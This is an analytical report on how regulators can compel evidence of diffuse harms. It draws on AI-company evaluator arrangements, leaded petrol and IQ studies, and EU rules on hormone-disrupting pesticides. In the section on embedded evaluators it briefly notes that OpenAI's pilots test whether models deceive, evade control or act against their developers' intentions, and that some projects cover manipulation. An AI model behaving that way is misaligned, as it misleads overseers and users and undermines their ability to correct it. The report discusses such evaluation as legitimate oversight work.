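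Such detailed records raise a privacy problem. A distinctive browsing history can identify someone even after their name is removed, and a platform's logs become even more sensitive when researchers link them to health records, which they must do to learn whether heavy use makes people ill. To reduce the risk, researchers can analyse the data inside a secure system and take out only the totals. This is slower and more expensive, but it removes most of the case for refusing access.

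Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator than from the public, since officials can read a file in confidence. Under REACH, the agency publishes the results of toxicity studies but normally keeps a mixture's full composition and the names of customers confidential. A similar division for AI would make findings about effects on users public and keep training methods confidential.

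Regulators can also collect data instead of acting on them. The 1926 committee asked for more research, which led to forty years of industry studies while the amount of lead in American petrol kept growing. Nriagu quotes a defender of leaded petrol who wrote as late as 1975 that ignorance was "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions". A regulator can guard against this by setting a deadline for each demand and announcing beforehand what it will do if the company misses it. It should also say which results would lead it to act, because otherwise a company can respond to every finding by asking for another study.

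### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Regulators cannot order a company to produce a document they have never heard of. Employees can tell them what exists, as Frances Haugen did in 2021 when she disclosed Facebook's internal research, but they risk their jobs and may be sued for breach of confidence. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation but usually protect only certain disclosures, so an employee's protection depends on which ones the law lists.

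Incident reporting requires the company itself to report specified events, so it does not depend on anyone's courage. It works well for accidents and for rare, striking injuries, but badly for diffuse harms, because nobody experiences a slight rise in a common illness as an incident.

A duty to report findings is more useful here. US chemicals law requires a company to inform EPA promptly of information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The duty had therefore failed for more than two decades, and the penalty was small for a company of that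 size. A reporting duty needs large fines and some chance of detection, which is another reason to protect whistleblowers.

### Powers over AI companies

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. It can demand documents and other information from a model's maker. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which applies to the most capable models, includes foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole, so it is wide enough to cover a diffuse harm.

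California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and to give the state reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

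SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of ten million people would not qualify. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, so a researcher who studied users' well-being and found such an effect would probably have to rely on other laws.

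### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is developing it and using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which outsiders cannot test from a distance.

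On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that the evaluators are to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. These terms are better than those for METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), when METR saw only the company's internal report and Anthropic could have blocked publication.

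A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ. OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication.

| Evaluation | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
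| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | High, by METR's description | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
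| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on models that it uses only internally |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion. He also quotes Apollo's interview terms, which allow Apollo to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

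METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose this and list the kinds of evidence affected, so readers know how much is missing but still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

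Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last problem is the most serious because better funding or stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not solve it. An evaluator that a company can dismiss is useful to a regulator only as a supplement to the power to compel evidence.

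OpenAI's pilots also focus on whether models deceive, evade control or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. Transluce will review tests for manipulation, which comes closest to a diffuse harm, but none of the four announced projects studies how months of use affect users. A regulator who suspects such an effect would still have to order the company to hand over the data.

### When withheld data count against the company

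Courts have long allowed an adverse inference, the assumption that evidence someone withholds would have hurt their case. In a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as if they were of the finest quality. Some regulators have a similar power. If a foreign exporter does not cooperate in an anti-dumping case, the US Commerce Department may choose the available facts that are less favourable to the exporter. Under the EU's new product liability rules, courts must presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered. These rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

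How much a refusal reveals depends on whether the company would also have refused if the data were harmless. In terms of odds:

odds of harm after refusal = odds before × (chance of refusal if the data show harm / chance of refusal if they do not)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's data show harm, and the company refuses to share them. If the company would refuse 90% of the time whether or not the data showed harm, the estimate stays at 30%. If it would refuse 90% of the time when the data showed harm but only 30% of the time when they didn't, the estimate rises to about 56%. A regulator can make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it, for example by offering to read the data in confidence and to pay for preparing them. If a company whose data showed no harm would then refuse only 10% of the time, while the 90% rate stayed the same,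 a refusal would raise the estimate from 30% to about 79%.

Anthropic's redactions show why the offer of confidentiality matters. A company that wants to avoid helping competitors would remove technical details whether or not they were alarming, so the public can infer little from the redactions. On 4 December, Byrne (2026), who chairs the business and science committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic after it declined to share the unredacted METR report. He accepted the case against publication had some basis and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. If Anthropic refuses, fear of publication will be a less convincing explanation, although the company could still worry about leaks.

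An adverse inference is fair only if the regulator had the authority to demand the data, asked for something specific and gave the company time to answer. The company must also have the data, or have had a duty to collect them. A company that fails to produce data under these conditions should at least lose the right to argue, as Kehoe did, that nobody has shown any harm. It should be able to reverse the inference at any time by producing the data. A refusal doesn't show how large the harm is, so a regulator choosing between a warning label and a ban still needs an estimate from another source.

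## Showing a causal effect when the mechanism is unknown

When the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in 1973, doctors knew that severe lead poisoning could cause seizures and brain damage. They did not know whether ordinary exposure affected children who seemed healthy. By comparing groups of children, researchers eventually found that ordinary exposure lowers IQ, although they still do not know exactly how.

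### Needleman's tooth study

Lead stays in the blood for only a month or two, so a blood test mainly measures recent exposure. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman used baby teeth instead, because lead builds up in them over years. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), he and his colleagues compared 58 Boston-area schoolchildren with high lead levels in their teeth to 100 with low levels. The high group had at least 27 parts per million and the low group less than 5.1, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. The two groups were similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ.

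The high-lead children scored four to five points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of language processing and attention. The researchers examined 39 other variables and found that none explained the differences. Teachers rated the high-lead children worse on nine of 11 aspects of classroom behaviour.

Needleman compared only the children with the highest and lowest lead levels, which made a small effect easier to detect but told him less about the children in between. He also measured lead and IQ at about the same time, so he could not rule out that children with learning difficulties had swallowed more dirt and paint.

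Critics, including the psychologist Claire Ernhart, objected that Needleman had left out too many children and had not adjusted properly for differences between families. In 1983 an EPA panel concluded that his results neither supported nor refuted an effect of low-level lead, but the agency accepted the study after he reanalysed the data. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, both of whom had been defence experts in a lawsuit over lead pollution, accused him of scientific misconduct. His university and a federal office cleared him, though they found errors in his account of how he had chosen the children. A profile printed with Needleman (2008), *The Case of Deborah Rice*, blames industry "smear tactics", but the profile is sympathetic to him.

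About ten years after the first tests, the children with high lead levels were 7.4 times as likely as the others to have dropped out of school, according to a review by Lanphear (2024). That made chance an unlikely explanation, but a difference between the families could have produced both results. Other researchers had to repeat the work with better designs.

### Petrol lead and blood lead fall together

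Evidence on an earlier link in the chain, from petrol to blood, came from a US government health survey that tested a national sample between February 1976 and February 1980. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that average blood lead fell by 36.7% over that period, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). It fell in both sexes and in all races and age groups. CDC's analysts found that the fall could not be explained by laboratory error or by changes in the season of testing or the region or income of the people tested.

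The lead content of American petrol fell by about 50% over the same period, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects past predictions about the costs of regulation. If petrol caused the whole 37% fall in blood lead, and blood lead responds in proportion, then petrol had supplied about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood (37/50), including lead that reached them through dust and food. The estimate is rough, but it largely answers Judge Wilkey's question in the *Ethyl* case of whether removing lead from petrol would noticeably reduce total exposure. It doesn't show whether the lead in children's blood affected their intelligence.

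### Seven cohorts and 1,333 children

For that, researchers needed cohort studies, which follow the same people over time. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) combined seven of them, from four American cities, Mexico City, an Australian smelter town and Yugoslavia. The studies had measured the blood lead of 1,333 children repeatedly from birth or infancy and tested their IQ between about five and ten years of age.

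The researchers found that IQ followed the logarithm of blood lead more closely than blood lead itself. After adjustment for differences between families, their estimate was:

IQ points lost = 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead / lower blood lead)

Doubling blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points whatever the starting level, so each extra microgram does less damage than the one before.

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | 95% confidence interval | Points lost per µg/dL |
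|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.3 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.11 |

More than half of the loss occurs below 10 µg/dL, the US threshold for concern about a child's exposure in 2005. The evidence that the loss is steepest at low levels is weaker than the evidence that lead has some effect. Only 103 children had never exceeded 7.5 µg/dL, and 69 of them came from one city, Rochester. The slope was significantly steeper for these children than for the rest, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers divided the children at 10 µg/dL instead.

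In 2019 Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues published a correction because they had used the wrong IQ scores for the Boston children and had overstated some of those children's early lead levels. EPA and others found that the errors had only minor effects.

### Could something else explain the lower scores?

A confounder is a factor that affects both the exposure and the outcome, and so makes them appear linked. Poverty is a likely confounder in studies of lead and IQ, because poor families are more likely to live in old houses with flaking lead paint, and their children do worse on IQ tests for many other reasons.

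Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for how much stimulation and support the home provided. These adjustments lowered the figure in the formula from 4.66 to 2.70, removing about two-fifths of the original association. A hidden confounder would have to remove more than these four factors did together to eliminate the rest. Adjusting for six more factors, including the mother's smoking and drinking in pregnancy, changed the estimate by less than 5%. The researchers also repeated the analysis seven times, leaving out a different study each time, and got figures between 2.36 and 2.94.

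These tests cannot detect a confounder that nobody measured, such as the mother's depression, or fully correct for one that was measured badly. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected to using blood lead at the time of the IQ test as the main measure. The studies had set out to examine earlier exposure, and the later measure might predict IQ better because it reflected something else about the child's home. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, originally including Ernhart, had agreed beforehand to use whichever measure had the strongest association with IQ. Such an agreement prevents researchers from picking a measure after seeing the results they like, but it doesn't answer Ernhart's objection, because the measure with the strongest association could also be the most confounded. The similar IQ losses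 found with the other three measures of exposure do weaken the objection.

Lead and poverty were not equally linked everywhere, which is a better reason to doubt that poverty explains everything. The Boston families were mostly well educated, and the mothers' average IQ was about 124. When David Bellinger and others tested their children at age ten, each extra 10 µg/dL of blood lead at age two still went with a loss of 5.8 IQ points. But when Mazumdar, Bellinger and colleagues retested 43 members of this group at about 29, in *Low-level environmental lead exposure in childhood and adult intellectual function* (2011), adjusting for the mother's IQ cut the estimated loss from 1.89 to 1.11 points per µg/dL, and the result was no longer significant. They suggest that cleverer mothers may have kept their children away from lead, and that the adjustment may therefore be a mistake. This argument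 is weak, because if a mother's intelligence affects both her child's exposure and her child's IQ, it is a confounder and should be adjusted for.

In *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children*, Koller, Brown and colleagues (2004) made a different criticism, that lead explains only 1–4% of the variation in children's cognitive ability, while social and parenting factors explain 40% or more. This matters for confounding, because a small error in measuring those factors could look like an effect of lead. But the share of variation that lead explains is a poor guide to the size of the harm. If every child in a country had the same blood lead, lead would explain none of the variation between them, even if it had lowered every child's score by five points.

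More recently, *Quantifying uncertainty* (Sell, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) combined twelve studies, including a reanalysis of the seven cohorts, and estimated a similar average loss of 2.3 to 2.5 points, compared with 2.70 from the formula above. The results varied a great deal, and three of the twelve estimates were close to zero. The less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. Excluding the studies with a high risk of bias lowered the estimate to about 2.0 or 2.1. Lead very probably lowers IQ, but its effect may be somewhat smaller than the 2005 figures imply.

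### What a five-point shift does to a population

A loss of five points would be hard to notice in one child, whose score can vary by that much between two tests. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. Scores approximately follow a normal distribution, so the share of children below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, depends on how many standard deviations 70 lies below the average:

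(100 − 70) / 15 = 2.00, which puts about 2.3% of children below 70

(95 − 70) / 15 = 1.67, which puts about 4.8% of children below 70

A five-point fall in the average therefore more than doubles the number of children below 70, adding about 25,000 in a population of a million. It also cuts the share above 130 from about 2.3% to 1.0%. A two-point fall would raise the share below 70 to about 3.1%. These figures assume that every child loses the same amount. If children who score low lose more, the increase below 70 will be larger.

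Most of the total loss can also occur among children whose blood lead is below the official threshold for poisoning. In *Childhood lead exposure in France*, Pichery, Bellanger and colleagues (2011) estimated that 4.7 million young French children had lost a total of about 3.1 million IQ points to lead. The 5,333 children at or above the threshold of 10 µg/dL accounted for about 1% of this loss. More than half came from children between 1.5 and 2.4 µg/dL, whom the researchers assumed to have lost one point each. If that assumption is right, a regulator who addressed only the worst cases would miss nearly all of the harm.

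### Hill's nine viewpoints applied to lead

The nine viewpoints of Hill are not a checklist with a pass mark, and lead does well on some and badly on others.

| Viewpoint | Question | Lead and children's IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Small: about seven points between lightly and heavily exposed children |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places and by different methods? | Mostly, though the size varies and a few studies find nothing |
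| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | No: lead also has links to attention problems, kidney disease and heart disease |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes in the cohort studies, though lead at the time of the test was the main measure |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Yes, but each extra microgram appears to do less |
| Plausibility | Does current biology offer an explanation? | Yes: lead mimics calcium, which nerve cells use for signalling |
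| Coherence | Does the claim conflict with known facts about the illness? | No: high doses of lead plainly damage the brain |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | In rodents and monkeys, yes; in children, the evidence is weaker |
| Analogy | Does anything similar have a similar effect? | Yes: methylmercury also harms the developing brain at low doses |

The main experiment on children was an American trial that began in the 1990s. Researchers gave 780 toddlers with blood lead of 20 to 44 µg/dL either a drug that removes lead from the body or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead by an average of 4.5 µg/dL over six months, but the treated children scored no better on later IQ tests. This is weak evidence against an effect because the trial was too small to reliably detect the expected difference. The children started at about 26 µg/dL, and the 2005 formula predicts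 that such a reduction from that level would raise IQ by about half a point. A trial of 780 children has a margin of error of about two points. The damage may also have been permanent by the time treatment began.

The evidence on lead is weakest on strength of association, the viewpoint Hill put first. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, a much weaker link than the one between smoking and lung cancer, and Hill could easily think of other habits of smokers that might explain it. But he thought there was good evidence that smoking was a cause, and he warned against dismissing an association merely because it was slight.

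Hill was "convinced we cannot demand" plausibility, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on vermin carried by other passengers, but body lice do spread typhus. Plausibility can also be too easy to find, because a researcher who already has a result can usually think of some biological story to fit it. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) observe in *Turtles all the way down* that many researchers describe a possible mechanism at length because they assume that having one improves their work.

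### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter rule than Hill's. They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. A statistical association may be due to a confounder, and a mechanism may bring no overall benefit because something else cancels it out. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths, but a large trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die.

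The usual counterexamples are causes that people discovered before they understood the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution after dissecting corpses. The death rate among mothers fell from about one in nine in 1846 to about one in 80 in 1848, decades before bacteriologists could explain why. Hill described a similar case at a Welsh nickel refinery. Over ten years, 16 of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when he would have expected one, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, which is very rare. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet he doubted that anyone would hesitate to say the refinery posed a grave hazard.

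Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Semmelweis had such evidence, because a colleague whose finger was cut during an autopsy had died with the same signs of disease as the mothers. The defenders also say that the thesis is about when a claim is established, and that a doctor or regulator may reasonably act sooner.

The first reply saves the thesis but makes it much weaker. If good statistical evidence has ruled out chance, bias and confounding, something must connect the exposure to the harm, so the same evidence also supports the existence of a mechanism. The evidence on lead, including the animal experiments, easily meets this lenient version of the thesis. It does not meet a version that requires details of the mechanism, because Lanphear and colleagues could not link any particular mechanism to the lower scores.

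### Natural experiments and negative controls

Researchers can also reduce the risk of confounding without studying the mechanism by using a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health or circumstances. The classic case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854, thirty years before the bacterium was isolated. Two companies supplied water in the same districts, often to houses in the same street, but only one of them drew its water from a part of the Thames polluted with sewage. As Hill recounts, that company's customers suffered 71 deaths per 10,000 houses in the first weeks of the epidemic, compared with 5 among the other company's. Rich and poor households used both companies, so poverty could hardly explain the difference.

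The removal of lead from petrol was a natural experiment on a much larger scale. Hans Grönqvist, Peter Nilsson and Per-Olof Robling (2020) followed about 800,000 Swedish children, whose exposure fell by different amounts depending on where and when they were born. Those with less exposure did better at school and later in life. The effects were larger above a certain level of exposure, which fits poorly with the 2005 curve, since that curve is steep at low exposure. Unleaded petrol also allowed carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which removed other pollutants, so such a study could attribute some of their effects to lead. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, provides a cleaner test because it switched to unleaded fuel in 2007 while the races went on as before. Alex Hollingsworth and colleagues found that pupils with more exposure to the leaded fuel had lower test scores.

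A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect but a confounder would. If an association appears there too, something is wrong with the study. In a study of older Americans, for instance, people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die than unvaccinated people, even before the flu season began. The vaccine could not have caused that difference, so the vaccinated group must have been healthier to start with.

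Hill used the same idea when he wrote about specificity. In the 1920s he studied Lancashire cotton workers who cleaned raw cotton in dusty rooms. They had more than three times as much respiratory illness as other workers in the same mills, but no more illness of other kinds. If poverty or a habit of taking sick leave had caused the excess, both kinds of illness should have risen. For lead, researchers could use blood lead measured some years after an IQ test. Later exposure cannot change an earlier score, so if it predicted that score as well as earlier exposure did, they would have reason to suspect that the child's home, rather than lead, explained the link. The test would need families whose exposure had changed between the earlier and later measurements, because a child's lead levels at different ages are usually similar. A negative control is only informative if the confounder would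 affect it about as much as the real comparison, which researchers can rarely confirm.

### When a regulator needs the mechanism

A regulator needs to know how lead gets from a product into a child, because that determines whether to act on petrol, paint or water pipes. What lead does in the brain matters much less for this choice. Lanphear and colleagues argued for reducing exposure without waiting to find out.

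Knowing the mechanism matters more when a regulator has to go beyond the people and doses studied. Half of young children in France had less than 1.5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, below nearly all the levels in the 2005 analysis. A regulator cannot tell from the statistics alone whether the curve continues down to zero, and Van Landingham (2020) argues that uncontrolled confounding makes such extrapolation unreliable. Knowing the mechanism could show whether the body can cope with very small amounts. It could also indicate whether a result in young children applies to adults, or whether another chemical that works in the same way is likely to be harmful.

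Substitutes raise the same problem. To replace the octane that lead had provided, refiners increased the share of other compounds in petrol, including benzene. Regulators already knew the dangers of benzene from studies of workers. A new substitute has no such record, so before it is sold, regulators can judge it only from laboratory tests and the effects of similar substances. EU law on hormone-disrupting chemicals also requires evidence of how the chemical acts in the body.

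A regulator can restrict an exposure without knowing the mechanism if the studies cover people and doses similar to those the restriction would cover, and if the restriction removes the exposure itself rather than changing one feature of the product.

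## Deciding whether to require a mechanism, and the case of hormone-disrupting chemicals

A regulator can often restrict an exposure without knowing how it does harm, but some laws require an explanation. EU pesticide law requires one for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that cause harm by interfering with hormones. Hormones control growth, puberty, reproduction and metabolism at very low concentrations, so small amounts of a chemical that mimics or blocks them could slightly affect many people. In November 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Environment Programme published their first major review of the subject since 2012. WHO's *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth* (2026) reports that the review found the evidence linking these chemicals to harm has become stronger and broader.

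The EU rules are based on WHO's 2002 definition of an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that alters the functions of the hormone system and "consequently" causes adverse health effects. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "consequently", which requires that the hormonal change cause the harm. A pesticide that damages the testes of rats is toxic to reproduction whatever the reason, but it is an endocrine disruptor only if it does the damage through the hormone system.

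### Three conditions and a softer third

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018) turned this definition into a legal test. A pesticide ingredient counts as an endocrine disruptor for humans if it meets three conditions:

- it shows an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring;
- it has an endocrine mode of action, which means that it alters the function of the hormone system;
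- the adverse effect is a consequence of the endocrine mode of action.

The same conditions apply to biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives. An effect counts as adverse only if it impairs how the organism functions or copes with stress, or makes it more vulnerable to other influences. A brief change in hormone levels that the body corrects does not qualify.

Requiring all three makes the test harder to pass than it looks. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a pesticide has an adverse effect and 80% sure that it alters hormones. If both are true, they are 70% sure that one causes the other. The probability that the pesticide meets the whole test is then

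0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

even though the evidence on each condition is fairly good.

The regulation softens the causal condition by letting assessors establish the link through "biological plausibility", judged by current scientific knowledge. They need a recognised route from that kind of hormonal change to that kind of harm, but they do not have to trace every step in the affected animals. For example, toxicologists know that male rats deprived of testosterone's effects in the womb are born with a shorter distance between anus and genitals. If a pesticide blocks testosterone in cell tests and shortens this distance in male pups, the link is plausible. The EU made plausibility a requirement, which Hill refused to do, but it is easier to meet than proof of the full mechanism.

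Assessors must disregard effects that are only a consequence of other poisoning. For instance, rats too ill to eat may reach puberty late because they are underfed. But harm seen in animals counts unless evidence shows that it is irrelevant to humans, so the burden of proof on this point falls on whoever defends the product.

A dispute over the herbicide cinmethylin shows why that burden matters. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, concluded in December 2025 that cinmethylin meets the criteria. Exposed rats had heavier thyroids, lower levels of thyroid hormones and more of the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The company says that tests on human liver cells show the effect does not occur in people. PAN Europe (2026), a network of anti-pesticide groups, replies that such tests are not part of the required data or the official guidance and cannot override several standard animal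 studies. The company's argument has some basis, because some chemicals make rats' livers break down thyroid hormone in a way that matters much less in people. But the burden is on the company, and a method that regulators have not yet validated is weak support.

### The guidance applied to bisphenol AF

In June 2018, EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, published guidance on applying the criteria. It concentrates on the hormonal effects for which standard tests exist, namely those involving oestrogens, androgens (such as testosterone), thyroid hormones and the body's production of steroid hormones.

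Manufacturers use bisphenol AF, a relative of bisphenol A, to make heat-resistant rubber. It is not a pesticide, but Laura Escrivá and colleagues used it as a trial case in 2021 and concluded that it met the criteria.

Assessors first gather all the relevant evidence. For a pesticide, this means the company's own standard tests and published studies found through a systematic search. For bisphenol AF, most of the evidence comes from published research. Assessors then judge how reliable each study is and how much it bears on the question.

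Next they group the results by what each can show. In cell tests, bisphenol AF activates an oestrogen receptor more strongly than bisphenol A does, which is evidence of hormonal activity but not of harm. Female rats given high doses for 28 days had disturbed reproductive cycles, which are evidence of both. A fall in the number of pups would also be harmful, but it could have many causes besides hormones.

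The assessors must then decide whether they have enough data. If a company has run all the required animal tests and found no hormone-related harm, the substance passes, whatever its effects in cells. If important tests are missing, the company may have to run more. The most demanding test is a reproduction study that exposes rats from before conception into adulthood and can use more than a thousand animals. Bisphenol AF already shows signs of harm, so its assessment continues.

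The assessors now propose a mode of action, an outline of the steps from exposure to harm. When researchers gave adult male rats high doses of bisphenol AF for two weeks, testosterone in the blood fell, while the pituitary hormones that stimulate the testes rose. If the chemical had mainly suppressed the signal from the pituitary, those hormones should have fallen too. The results suggest that it acts on the testes, which make too little testosterone for the organs that depend on it.

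Assessors check such an outline against the data. The hormonal change should come before the harm and occur at similar or lower doses, and general toxicity should not explain the results better. Assessors do not need to know which molecules in the testes the chemical affects. If toxicologists already recognise the type of harm as hormonal, the guidance lets assessors treat the link as plausible unless there is good evidence for another explanation.

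Assessors reach a yes-or-no decision, and a separate one for wildlife. Both depend on many judgments about which studies to trust and how to combine them, so two competent teams could reach different answers from the same data.

### Nineteen years from strategy to criteria

The EU adopted a strategy on endocrine disruptors in 1999. In 2009 it passed a pesticide law that normally allows an endocrine disruptor to be approved only if people's exposure to it is negligible. The law did not say how to identify endocrine disruptors, but it gave the Commission until December 2013 to propose scientific criteria.

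In the meantime, regulators used cruder interim rules. The main test classed a pesticide as an endocrine disruptor if it was suspected of causing both cancer and reproductive harm, without requiring evidence that it affected hormones. In 2015 EFSA reported that one substance met this test although it was unlikely to disrupt hormones in mammals. Others did not meet the interim rules although some of their effects might be hormonal. Regulators could apply these rules without investigating mechanisms, but sometimes identified the wrong substances.

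The Commission missed its deadline. Sweden sued in 2014 under the biocides law, which set a similar deadline, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled in *Sweden v Commission* that the Commission had failed in a clear duty. The Commission had argued that it first needed to assess the impact of the possible criteria. The court replied that the law did not make the deadline depend on such an assessment, and that the criteria had to be based on science, independently of economic considerations.

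The European Commission attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject and noted that no other country had adopted legally binding criteria. EUbusiness reports a different explanation, that the chemical industry had lobbied against the criteria and American negotiators had objected to them in trade talks. The science was difficult, but the Commission also wanted to study the economic effects of a definition, which suggests that the difficulty was not the only reason for the delay.

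The European Commission published draft criteria in June 2016. The European Parliament blocked a later version in October 2017 because it exempted some pesticides designed to disrupt the hormones of the pests they target. That December, national governments endorsed revised criteria without the exemption, Endocrine News reported. The criteria took effect for biocides in June 2018 and for pesticides on 10 November 2018, almost five years after the deadline.

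Many pesticide files lacked the data that the new criteria required, and the EU allowed companies up to 30 months to supply it. More than a decade after the pesticide law entered into force, the health campaign group HEAL complained that it knew of only one ingredient, the fungicide mancozeb, publicly identified as an endocrine disruptor for humans.

### Two fungicides still on sale

The cases of fludioxonil and cyprodinil, pesticides that farmers use on fruit, vegetables and other crops, can be used to distinguish delays in establishing proof from political delays. Fludioxonil's approval was originally due to expire in 2018 and cyprodinil's in 2017, according to PAN Europe's *EU Member States obstruct ban on harmful Endocrine-Disrupting Pesticides*. The EU repeatedly extended both approvals while the assessments continued.

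EFSA identified fludioxonil as an endocrine disruptor in 2024. EDC-Free Europe, a coalition of campaign groups, summarises the findings as delayed sexual maturation, a shorter anogenital distance in males and longer reproductive cycles in females. EFSA also identified cyprodinil as an endocrine disruptor in its *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance cyprodinil* (2025). Once EFSA had reached these conclusions, neither case depended on further proof of a mechanism.

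National governments vote on such bans in a committee. A proposal needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so a minority of populous states can block it. The committee began discussing fludioxonil in December 2024. By mid-2025, PAN Europe counted nine states that opposed a ban, and the Commission had not formally proposed one for either fungicide. The committee had been discussing fludioxonil for almost a year when the Commission published its *Assessment of the experience gained from the application of the scientific criteria* (2025).

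The opponents want to use a derogation that allows a harmful pesticide for up to five years if farmers need it to control a serious danger to plants and have no other way to do so. Their argument has some merit. *Evaluating the Importance of Fludioxonil in Europe* (2025) argues that fludioxonil, used as a seed treatment for more than 25 years, remains essential for some crops as other fungicides become unavailable. But that argument is about the drawbacks of a ban, and more toxicology would not settle it.

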